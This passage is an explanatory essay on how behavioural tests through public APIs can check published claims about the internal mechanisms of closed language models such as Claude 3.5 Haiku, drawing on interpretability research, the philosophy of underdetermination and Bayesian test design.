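# Testing claims about the inner workings of closed AI models through their public interfaces

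## What companies report about their models' internals, and what outsiders can reach

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on closed models of this kind. The public can use a closed model, but the numbers that produce its answers stay on the company's servers, where only the developer can inspect them. The developer of an open model publishes the model itself, so anyone with enough hardware can study its internals.

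Some developers publish research on what happens inside their closed models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a much-discussed 2025 study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company had released in October 2024. They found, among other things, that the model often settles on a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends in that word. Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the model's internals, but outsiders can work out how it should behave if the finding is true, then prompt it to see whether it does. How much such a test can establish depends partly on what the researchers did inside the model and partly on what the public interface offers.

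### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, and special characters such as the line break. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The software around the model picks either the most probable token or a random one, with the draw weighted toward more probable tokens. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model runs once for each token of its answer.

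Each run is a long chain of arithmetic. The text passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token position, called its activations or internal activity. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, a design with two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information within a position, using many simple units called neurons.

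The strengths of the connections are the model's weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The model learns any procedure it has for rhyming or adding numbers during training. No programmer writes it, so even the model's developers need research to find it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's plain-language summary of the study, says these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

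### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

Interpretability is the field that tries to describe these procedures in terms people can follow. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Many researchers therefore look for features instead of studying single neurons. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers identify with a concept, such as "rabbit", "Texas" or "ends in 5". A circuit is a set of features or other components and the causal links through which they produce an output.

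*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's team obtained its features by training a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model. This network, a cross-layer transcoder, takes the model's activations at each layer as input and is trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. A penalty during training encourages it to use few features at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. To label a feature, the researchers looked at passages of text on which it was active and judged what the passages had in common. The team then replaced the MLP layers with the transcoder, left the attention layers unchanged, and called the result a replacement model.

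To study a particular prompt, the researchers adjust this copy further. They add correction terms, or "error nodes", which make up the difference between copy and original on that prompt, and they freeze attention in the pattern that the original used. After these adjustments the copy's output on the prompt matches the original's exactly. Its inner workings also become simple enough to trace, because the direct effect of one feature on another is now a product of two numbers:

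contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* = (activity of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

If a "Texas" feature were active at strength 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature were 0.5, it would contribute 2 to that feature. The "say Austin" feature becomes active if the contributions from all sources add up to more than a threshold. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows running from the prompt through the features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning program keeps only the most influential parts, typically about a tenth of the nodes. This reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. People then sort the remaining features by hand into groups with related meanings.

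A graph made this way describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original. They test the hypothesis by steering Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, which means raising or lowering its internal activity while it runs and watching what changes. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

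### What the March 2025 study found, and how far its findings reach

Four of the findings lend themselves to tests from outside:

- When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for candidate rhyme words often become active at the line break, before the second line begins, and influence how the model composes the line.
- For the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, while a more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside.
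- The model adds two-digit numbers along two parallel paths, one of which estimates the rough size of the sum while the other works out the last digit exactly.
- For the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model uses largely the same features for smallness and oppositeness, and language-specific features to produce the answer in the right language.

These findings come from selected prompts. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and say they suspect but cannot guarantee that it operates in others. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and the researchers describe them as "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by what their tools can detect. The one-in-four figure is the method's success rate. On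 the other prompts, the model may have used the same kinds of mechanism or quite different ones, and the researchers could not determine which with this method.

Anthropic states the claim more broadly in its summary for the general public. It writes that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead", without limiting this to the poems in which the researchers saw it happen, though it later warns that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. An outsider who tests hundreds of new poems is testing this broad version. A failed test would cast doubt on it, but the original study's finding about the carrot-and-rabbit couplet could still be correct.

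The replacement model is also an imperfect copy. By the team's measure of reconstruction error, the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku missed 21.7% of what it was supposed to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues also built a replacement for a small 18-layer research model, with a lower error of about 11.5%. Without correction terms, that copy's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which the team had chosen to exclude easy cases. The correction terms repair the output, but they can't be interpreted, and a copy can still produce the right output through different internal steps from the original's. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges this limitation, and the later *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives an example from a toy model whose true circuit the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder could replace a chain of several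 steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that matched the model's behavior, and the usual training penalty encouraged it to do so. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

Freezing attention leaves another gap, because the graph then shows what information moved between token positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to tokens coming after "(b)", but it doesn't show the interesting part, how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

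Because of these weaknesses, the claims depend largely on the steering experiments. The researchers fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of steering, so they could not relabel a feature to suit a result. They were less strict elsewhere, usually steering whole groups of features at once, trying the intervention at different layers, and using the layer with the largest effect. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic, since the technique holds activity at the chosen values up to a certain layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important check. The choice of labels cannot explain why the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". That change is good evidence that the state features can control the answer on that prompt, but much weaker evidence that the simplified diagram is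 complete.

### The state of interpretability in late 2026

Anthropic's team has since moved on from the program behind the 2025 study. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so outsiders can learn less from their text about how they reached an answer.

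Researchers also disagree about the right unit of description. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable without a second network to untangle them. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse units with short, predictive descriptions. Also in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what each neuron adds to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

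The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) answered with measurements on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, but they needed more neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that number rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Outsiders do not know whether the neuron results carry over to closed models with unpublished designs, as testingthewaters (2026) pointed out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

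The dispute matters less for tests from outside than one might expect. Even if the concept "rabbit" were represented by a handful of neurons and not by a learned feature, the claim that the model has the word ready before it starts the line would predict the same behavior.

### What outsiders can and cannot do

To repeat the March 2025 study, a researcher would need the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku to run the model and record its activations. Those activations are needed to train a replacement model, and Anthropic keeps its own dictionary of 30 million features private. Steering also requires the weights, because it changes the model's internal activity during a run. Anyone can explore the interactive graphs that Anthropic published for its case studies, but outsiders cannot request a graph for a new prompt, examine the prompts on which the method failed, or try a steering experiment that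 the researchers left out.

Newer tools follow the same pattern. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a system that translates a model's activations into readable descriptions. The researchers evaluated it on three Claude models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, and released the training code and trained versions for popular open models. Outside groups have also rebuilt the attribution-graph method for small open models, including Google's Gemma-2-2B. Outsiders can therefore use both methods on open models, but it remains unclear how closely a small open model resembles Claude.

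Outsiders communicate with the closed model itself through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send inputs to another and receive its outputs. An API does not show the model's internals, but it allows more than a chat window does. The basic tool is the prompt, which a tester can vary one word at a time over thousands of versions. Some APIs also accept a prefill, text that the tester places at the start of the model's reply and that the model must continue. For example, a tester can write the first half of a line of verse and have the model finish it, which helps test whether the ending was already fixed.

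The tester can also send the same prompt many times. The replies vary because the software usually draws tokens at random, so the tester can estimate the model's probabilities from how often each reply appears. If 50 of 100 couplets end in "rabbit", the estimate is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Where an interface reports token probabilities, the tester can read the next token's probability directly and detect small shifts that would otherwise take thousands of samples to find. The available options depend on the company and the model.

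Tests through public interfaces all relate the text that goes into a model to the text, or probabilities of text, that comes out. That can be enough for real discoveries. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other organizations credit purely behavioral experiments with revealing in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt) and with showing that a model's written reasoning can misstate how it reached its answer. They also list questions that are hard to resolve without looking inside the model, including whether models "truly plan, or just convincingly fake it".

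## Why the same behavior can come from different mechanisms

Evidence underdetermines a question when it fits two or more incompatible answers equally well. For claims about a model's internals, the evidence is the model's output, and the answers are descriptions of how the model produced it. Two systems have the same input-output behavior if, for every input, they give each possible output with the same probability. If two such systems use different internal steps, their behavior underdetermines the mechanism because it fits both sets of steps equally well.

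This leads to a short argument against testing closed models from outside:

1. Two systems can have identical input-output behavior and different internal mechanisms.
2. An API shows a tester only inputs and outputs.
3. Therefore no experiment through an API can tell such systems apart.

The reasoning is valid. Whatever prompts the tester picks, both systems produce any given record of replies with the same probability, so no number of replies is evidence for one system over the other. But the conclusion covers only systems that match on every input, so it doesn't by itself show that nobody outside Anthropic can test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. That would also require a mechanism without planning that behaves exactly as Haiku does, and some reason to think Haiku might contain it.

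### Two programs with the same outputs

It is easy to show that different mechanisms can produce identical behavior. The philosopher Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that answers the inputs 1 to 6 with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One rule that fits is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

The rule (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n returns n for the numbers 1 to 5, because one of the brackets is zero. For 6 it returns 120 + 6. Another program might compute the same product and then add 2n − n instead of n. Buller calls these two programs weakly equivalent because they give the same outputs for the same inputs, even though their intermediate states differ. Strong equivalence also requires their intermediate states to correspond one to one and occur in the same order. A programmer can always add another unnecessary step, so if one algorithm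 can compute a function, indefinitely many can.

A more ordinary problem is that the tester has tried too few inputs. Someone who gave the same computer only the numbers 1 to 5 would see it repeat each one, and could not distinguish it from a program that does nothing else. Trying 6 would reveal the difference, but no number would show whether the program computes "+ n" or "+ 2n − n". When two accounts of a closed model both fit the replies so far, the tester has to work out whether any prompt could distinguish them.

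*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. The claim that Haiku has a rhyme word ready before it starts the line is about internal steps, so matching outputs alone cannot establish it.

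### The dispute over mental images

Psychologists argued about the same problem in people in the 1970s. Most people can picture a chessboard or a friend's face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* entry distinguishes this experience, which hardly anyone now denies, from the theory that picture-like representations in the mind or brain cause it. Opponents of this theory, including the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, held that the mind stores abstract descriptions, which are more like sentences than pictures.

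Both camps appealed to experiments. In one by Cooper and Shepard, people had to say whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. They took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioral experiment of this kind could decide between pictures and descriptions. A theory of representation predicts nothing until someone adds a theory of the processes that use the representation, so experimenters always test the two as a pair. Given one pair, Anderson could construct another with a different representation and the same behavior. Let f translate each mental picture into a description, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. If the picture theory has a processing step T, such as a small rotation, the description theory can use the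 step

T′ = f · T · f⁻¹

Read from right to left, this turns the description back into a picture, applies T, and turns the result into a description again. With similar changes to how the mind takes in the stimulus and produces the response, the description theory makes all the same predictions. The processing could also be more direct. For the tilted letter, the mind could store a list of strokes and a number for the angle, and change that number a little at a time.

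The proof requires a translation that preserves every distinction the original representation makes and that can be computed in both directions. To match reaction times as well, Anderson had to assume that the mimicking system was fast enough to do its extra translations without taking longer than the original.

Critics attacked these conditions. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, listed the invertible translation as one of five fallacies in the argument and maintained that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. For example, if a description left out details that a picture kept, no translation could recover them, and a question about those details would distinguish the theories.

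Pylyshyn opposed the picture theory but also rejected Anderson's conclusion. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). In a later talk, *Rules and Representations* (1988), Pylyshyn distinguished the outputs of a process from evidence about the steps that produce them, and counted reaction times as evidence about steps. Suppose two theories predict the same reaction times, one because the number of mental operations grows with the task, the other because its author added an equation that yields the right numbers. Pylyshyn thought any psychologist would prefer the first theory. He also insisted that a claim about internal rules can be true or false even when nobody yet knows how to test it.

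Anderson's proof holds where its conditions hold, but it threatens claims about the format of a language model's representations far more than claims about which steps occur and when. The mimic goes through a state corresponding to every state of the original, in the same order. The two are strongly equivalent by Buller's definition, and Anderson agreed that the distinction between such systems becomes almost meaningless. If the original is a model that plans its rhymes and has a state that stands for "rabbit" before the line begins, the mimic will also have such a state, so it also plans, though it stores the plan in another format.

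Anderson also pointed out that most models do not fit the data, and that refuting one model refutes every model that behaves identically. Behavioral tests can therefore rule out whole groups of mechanisms, even if they can never narrow the possibilities to one mechanism.

Psychologists have often used reaction times to distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same behavior. Buller describes an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people saw a list of one to six digits and then said whether a particular digit had been on it. Their reaction times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position. This suggests that people scan the whole list even after they have found a match. The answers alone would not have shown this, because a search that stops at the match gives the same answers.

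Testers of language models mostly can't use response time to tell mechanisms apart. A standard transformer sends every token through the same stack of layers, whether the answer takes one internal step or several, so testers can learn little about the number of steps from the delay before a token. They have to look for differences in the text or the token probabilities instead.

### How much an experiment can tell

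Anderson's argument leaves open how much evidence an experiment provides when two mechanisms behave similarly but not identically. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a general answer. They begin with a claim about a mechanism and the set of all mechanisms that would make the claim false. They then ask how much the results of the available experiments would differ between the true mechanism and the closest mechanism in that set.

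Their measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an outcome has probability p under the true mechanism and q under a rival, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is the average strength of the evidence against the rival from one trial, and it is zero only when the two mechanisms give every outcome the same probability. The information distance, D*, is the average divergence per trial from the closest falsifying mechanism when the trials are divided optimally among the available experiments.

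He and colleagues prove that D* sets a minimum price. Suppose an experimenter wants a procedure that is sure to confirm the claim eventually if it is true, and that has at most a probability α of confirming it if it is false. On average the procedure needs at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the price can rise. Let α be 5%, so that log(1/α) is about 3, and let the true model answer "yes" to some prompt half the time. If the closest rival says "yes" 20% of the time, D* is about 0.22 and the experimenter needs at least 13 or 14 trials. If the rival says "yes" 45% of the time, D* falls to 0.005 and the price rises to about 600. If the rival also says "yes" exactly half the time, D* is zero, and no number of trials is enough.

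D* depends on the available experiments and the set of rival mechanisms. A tester with API access can only choose inputs and read outputs. If the set includes every imaginable mechanism, it includes perfect mimics, and D* is zero for any claim about internals that would be false of some mimic. If the set includes only mechanisms that training might produce, D* may well be above zero. The skeptical argument from the start of this section also depends on which rivals are included.

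He and colleagues built a pair of small systems for which D* is exactly zero. One is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other. It has four on-off units, each of which reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units are noisy and follow this rule between 78% and 85% of the time. The other is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel in one direction and each unit copies the one before it with 69.7% reliability. The experimenter sets an input unit and reads an output unit two steps later. In both systems the output matches the input about 58% of the time.

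The signal passes through all the other units in the recurrent network but follows a single path in the chain. The systems also differ in integrated information, which one theory identifies with consciousness: the network has 0.28 bits and the chain has zero. Behavioral trials at this delay cannot distinguish the two systems. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds in about four.

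He and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin of this kind at any chosen delay. Systems can therefore behave alike and differ inside far beyond toy arithmetic. However, the match holds only at the chosen delay and requires the right amount of noise in the chain. If each unit copied with 75% reliability instead of 69.7%, the chain's output would match its input 62.5% of the time, and roughly 630 readings of the output alone would be expected to give odds of 20 to 1.

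### Trained networks that agree on the answers

Nobody tunes a trained network to imitate another's noise, so it matters whether training alone produces networks that behave alike but work differently. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a string of six binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy on the 64 possible strings, so a tester who saw only their chosen answers could not tell them apart.

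To look inside the networks, the researchers ran each one on one string, replaced the activity of some of its hidden units with their activity on another string, and checked whether the answer changed to fit the replacement. They counted how many units they had to replace for the answer to change this way more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

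Language models vary in a similar way. A study by He and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of the same design on unfinished sentences. For example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". The five models shared a training recipe and differed only in the random numbers used to start it. All six models were right at least 98.9% of the time. By the 90% standard, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) to carry the answer, while each of the other five needed two. The study also tested three larger models from one family on recalling a country's capital. All three were at least 99.9% accurate, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, and the models with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three.

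These results show that training leaves some internal details open, but they don't show that different mechanisms can produce identical behavior, because equally accurate models can still behave differently. Two networks can both be right every time while one gives the right answer a probability of 99% and the other 80%, and an interface that reports token probabilities would reveal the difference. The head counts also depend on the chosen threshold. At 95% instead of 90%, one language model went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of its training. Needing a third head to clear a threshold is a much smaller difference than choosing a rhyme at the start of a line instead of at its end. An outsider is unlikely to be able to count attention heads from a model's replies, but the order of major steps may still affect the text.

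### When the inside is open to view

Like behavior, internal evidence can fit several different mechanisms if it covers only part of a system. When He and colleagues left one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded, systems whose integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits produced identical recordings. The largest possible value for such a system is 1.21 bits, so the recordings left integrated information almost completely undetermined. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, setting one hidden unit by hand removed a similar ambiguity.

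The team had full access to seven open language models and confirmed 220 of the 223 claims it had registered in advance. Most of these claims had the form "some set of at most k attention heads is enough". Finding one set that works proves such a claim, but other sets might work just as well.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how many explanations can fit one network. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. Their main example is a tiny network trained to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could list every possible circuit and test each on its own.

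One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each allowed, on average, about 536 different readings of its neurons as logic gates. For example, suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. Someone who counts any activity above 0.2 as "on" will read the neuron as an OR gate. Someone who sets the cutoff at 0.6 will read it as an AND gate, and the measurements fit both readings.

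Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where changing the activity had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The steering experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku also test a proposed mechanism by intervening on it. An intervention can have the predicted effect even when an incompatible explanation passes the same test.

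As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so the two trends point in opposite directions for them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large models, but ask anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at scale to show why.

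*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places these results in a wider pattern of false findings. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without the proper statistical correction, a standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends running each method on such a network as a control.

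It also distinguishes two reasons why one behavior can have several explanations. The first is underspecification, which affects studies of behavior because many mechanisms fit the same inputs and outputs. Studies that intervene on internals face overdetermination, because a large network can contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the behavior. A researcher who removes one pathway may see no change, and one who isolates a pathway may mistake it for the whole mechanism. The recommended remedies are to restrict the explanations under consideration for underspecification, and to ask the system more varied questions for overdetermination.

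Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the search for a single true mechanism, arguing that a network's own computation is a definite target against which researchers can judge an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not reject this view, but points out that anyone who holds it still needs evidence that singles out one explanation.

Anthropic's claims about Haiku rest on experiments inside the model, but those experiments may also fit more than one explanation, which narrows the gap between behavioral and internal evidence for an outsider. Two explanations that make the same prediction about the original couplet may make different predictions about new couplets, which an outsider can test. Asking more questions can reduce but never increase the number of explanations that fit all the answers exactly.

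### What limits the argument in practice

Many mechanisms that would behave exactly like a given model are implausible. For example, a table listing a reply for every prompt could reproduce any model's behavior, but no real network could contain one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. Since a model has a limited number of weights and has to handle prompts it has never seen, it is more likely to use procedures that work for many inputs, though it can still memorize common inputs.

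Buller holds that data are relevant evidence only if they help to choose between competing theories. By that standard, a tester needs prompts for which the claimed mechanism and a few plausible alternatives would produce different outputs. For rhyme, the obvious alternative is a model that writes the line word by word and selects a rhyme only at the end. If that model would write noticeably different lines, an experiment can count against it, even though no experiment could rule out an imaginary model that perfectly mimics the claimed mechanism's output.

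Simplicity is a poor guide to which competing explanations are worth considering. Sternberg's subjects apparently kept searching after they had found the digit, which is not the most efficient method. Even for the XOR networks, so many explanations fit that a preference for small circuits could not narrow them to one. Haiku used two paths at once to get from Dallas to Austin, so a tester who assumed a single mechanism would have been wrong. Experiments on open models are a better source of alternative explanations because they show what training produces.

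A system's mistakes are also harder to mimic exactly than its correct answers. Training pushes all successful models toward the same right answers, even if their mechanisms differ, but there is much less reason for them to make the same mistakes on the same inputs. Errors can therefore reveal differences in mechanism that correct answers hide. For example, a machine that cannot hold numbers above 999 could return its input n either directly or by computing 2n − n. Both methods work for 400, but only the direct method works for 600, because the other has to compute 1,200 first.

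Errors can also mislead testers about a model's mechanism. Language models learn from text that contains human mistakes, so a model may repeat a common one without going through the process that led people to make it. A mistake that rarely appears in the training text is better evidence, especially if the claimed mechanism predicts that specific wrong answer. Arithmetic is useful for finding such mistakes because a tester can pose sums that few people have ever written down. If the model gets all of them right, the tester can make the sums harder or, where the interface reports token probabilities, check which wrong answers were most probable.

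## Turning a claim about internals into a prediction, and weighing the result

A tester can turn a claim about a closed model's internals into a prediction about its text in five steps:

1. State the claim, including the kinds of input it covers.
2. Split it into what the model computes, by which steps, and where in the network.
3. Name the rival mechanisms that could produce the behavior already seen.
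4. Find an input for which the claim and its rivals predict different outputs.
5. Decide what to measure, and what result will count as a success, before running the test.

### The parts of a claim

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, such as source code or old emails. Suppose lines can be at most 50 characters long, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would make it 51, so the model has to start a new line first. A shorter word, such as "tin", would have fit. The model can't see how much room is left the way a person can, because its tokens come without character counts.

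The Anthropic team describes what the model computes, the steps it takes, and where in the model they happen. The model computes whether the next word fits on the line. To do this, it counts the characters since the last line break, estimates the line width from earlier lines, works out how many characters remain, and compares that number with the length of the word it is about to write. The character count occupies a six-dimensional part of the model's early-layer activity, and particular attention heads compare it with the line width.

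This division loosely follows the vision researcher David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Marr's levels to neural networks and point out that almost nothing is unknown about the lowest one, matrix multiplication on computer chips. For a claim like the one about line breaks, a more useful question is which layers, heads and features carry out the computation.

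Behavior is good evidence about what a model computes. A tester can wrap text at 30, 50 or 80 characters and see whether the model breaks lines in the right places. Behavior can also be evidence about the steps the model uses, because different procedures fail on different inputs. A model that counts words instead of characters will break lines in the wrong places when the words are unusually short. But behavior is usually weak evidence about where a computation happens, because the model could have written the same text if training had put the character count one layer later or in other attention heads. Location affects behavior mainly when it limits which steps are possible, as when a network has too few layers to carry out a procedure.

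### Finding an input that separates the rivals

An experiment on small open models shows why the choice of input matters. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. Two rules fit all the training examples. The counting rule accepts any string with equally many opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to come after the opening parenthesis it closes. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". Every model was at least 99% accurate on new strings of the kinds it had seen in training.

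The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Most models followed one rule or the other quite consistently. A small group followed neither, and accepted any of these unfamiliar strings that began with an opening parenthesis. These models could not have relied on this shortcut for the training strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones.

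A tester who knew of only the two intended rules could easily misread a model that used the shortcut. Such a model rejects "))((", as a nesting model does, but accepts "())(", as a counting model does, so the tester would need both kinds of string to identify it. There may always be rival explanations that nobody has thought of, but published research can help to find some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two teams studied the same model on the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms.

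Internal research can also suggest inputs that an outsider would be unlikely to try. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the attention heads involved in counting characters, which normally attend to the previous line break, sometimes attended to the string "@@". In listings of code changes, this string marks the start of a changed section, where a line count might sensibly restart. They therefore inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminum, keeping the line the same length. The model had given a line break a probability of 0.79, and the insertion disrupted that prediction.

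The team also tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. The few strings with large effects were mostly used in code or as separators. Strings that distracted the attention heads more tended to have larger effects.

These results could also mean that the model took the symbols as a sign that it was reading code, and so stopped expecting the lines to have a fixed width. But Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model which of two lines was shorter, and "@@" misled it there too. When the text after the "@@" was longer than the entire other line, the model chose the other line as shorter. We would expect this if the count restarts at "@@", but would have no reason to expect it if the model had merely switched to reading code. An outsider who repeated the experiment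 would have good evidence that something in the model restarts the count, but would learn little about which heads do it.

### How far a result should change one's confidence

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result on a tester's confidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

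The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves confidence unchanged, and ratios further from 1 change it more.

Suppose a tester is 60% confident that a model counts characters, so the odds are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The main rival hypothesis is that the model counts words and starts a new line after the usual number. The tester plans to give the model 100 unfinished passages and will count the test as passed if the model correctly decides whether to start a new line in at least 80.

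One option is to run the test on ordinary prose. The tester expects a character counter to pass with probability 0.9. Lines of equal length tend to contain similar numbers of words, so a word counter would often be right too, and the tester estimates a 0.7 probability of a pass if a rival explanation is true. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, and raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.93, a probability of about 0.66.

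The tester could instead end each passage with a line of short words. If the earlier lines have about nine words each, nine two-letter words fill only 26 of the 50 characters, including the spaces between them. A model that counts characters will continue the line, while one that counts words will start a new one. Suppose the chance of a pass is still 0.9 if the claim is true but only 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 9, which raises the odds of the claim to 13.5 and its probability to about 0.93.

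For a failed test, the tester uses the probabilities of failing. With ordinary prose they are 0.1 and 0.3, so the odds fall to 0.5. With short words they are 0.1 and 0.9, and the odds fall to about 0.17.

| Test | Chance of a pass if the claim is true | Chance of a pass if it is false | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
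| Short words | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

The ordinary-prose test can weaken the claim more than it can support it. Almost any competent model would pass, so a pass is only weak evidence that the model counts characters, but a model that does count them would be unlikely to fail.

The chance of a pass if the claim is false is an average over all the rival explanations, weighted by how plausible each one is. If the tester gives word counting 80% of the weight and a 5% chance of passing, and gives unknown mechanisms the other 20% and a 30% chance, the total is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.1. The tester can estimate some of these numbers through trials, for example by writing a short program that counts words and seeing how often it passes. The starting confidence in the claim is harder to justify. It depends on the evidence from inside the model, with some allowance for developers publishing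 the cases in which their methods worked.

Real mechanisms may also fall between the options. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Haiku's attention heads multiply a rough token count by an average length of about four characters, then correct for longer or shorter tokens. A model that corrected too little would behave partly like a character counter and partly like a word counter. It is therefore better to record how far off each line break is than only whether the model passed the test.

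### The other assumptions behind a prediction

A claim about a mechanism predicts nothing about a reply without further assumptions, which philosophers of science call auxiliary assumptions. Three matter in almost every test of a language model:

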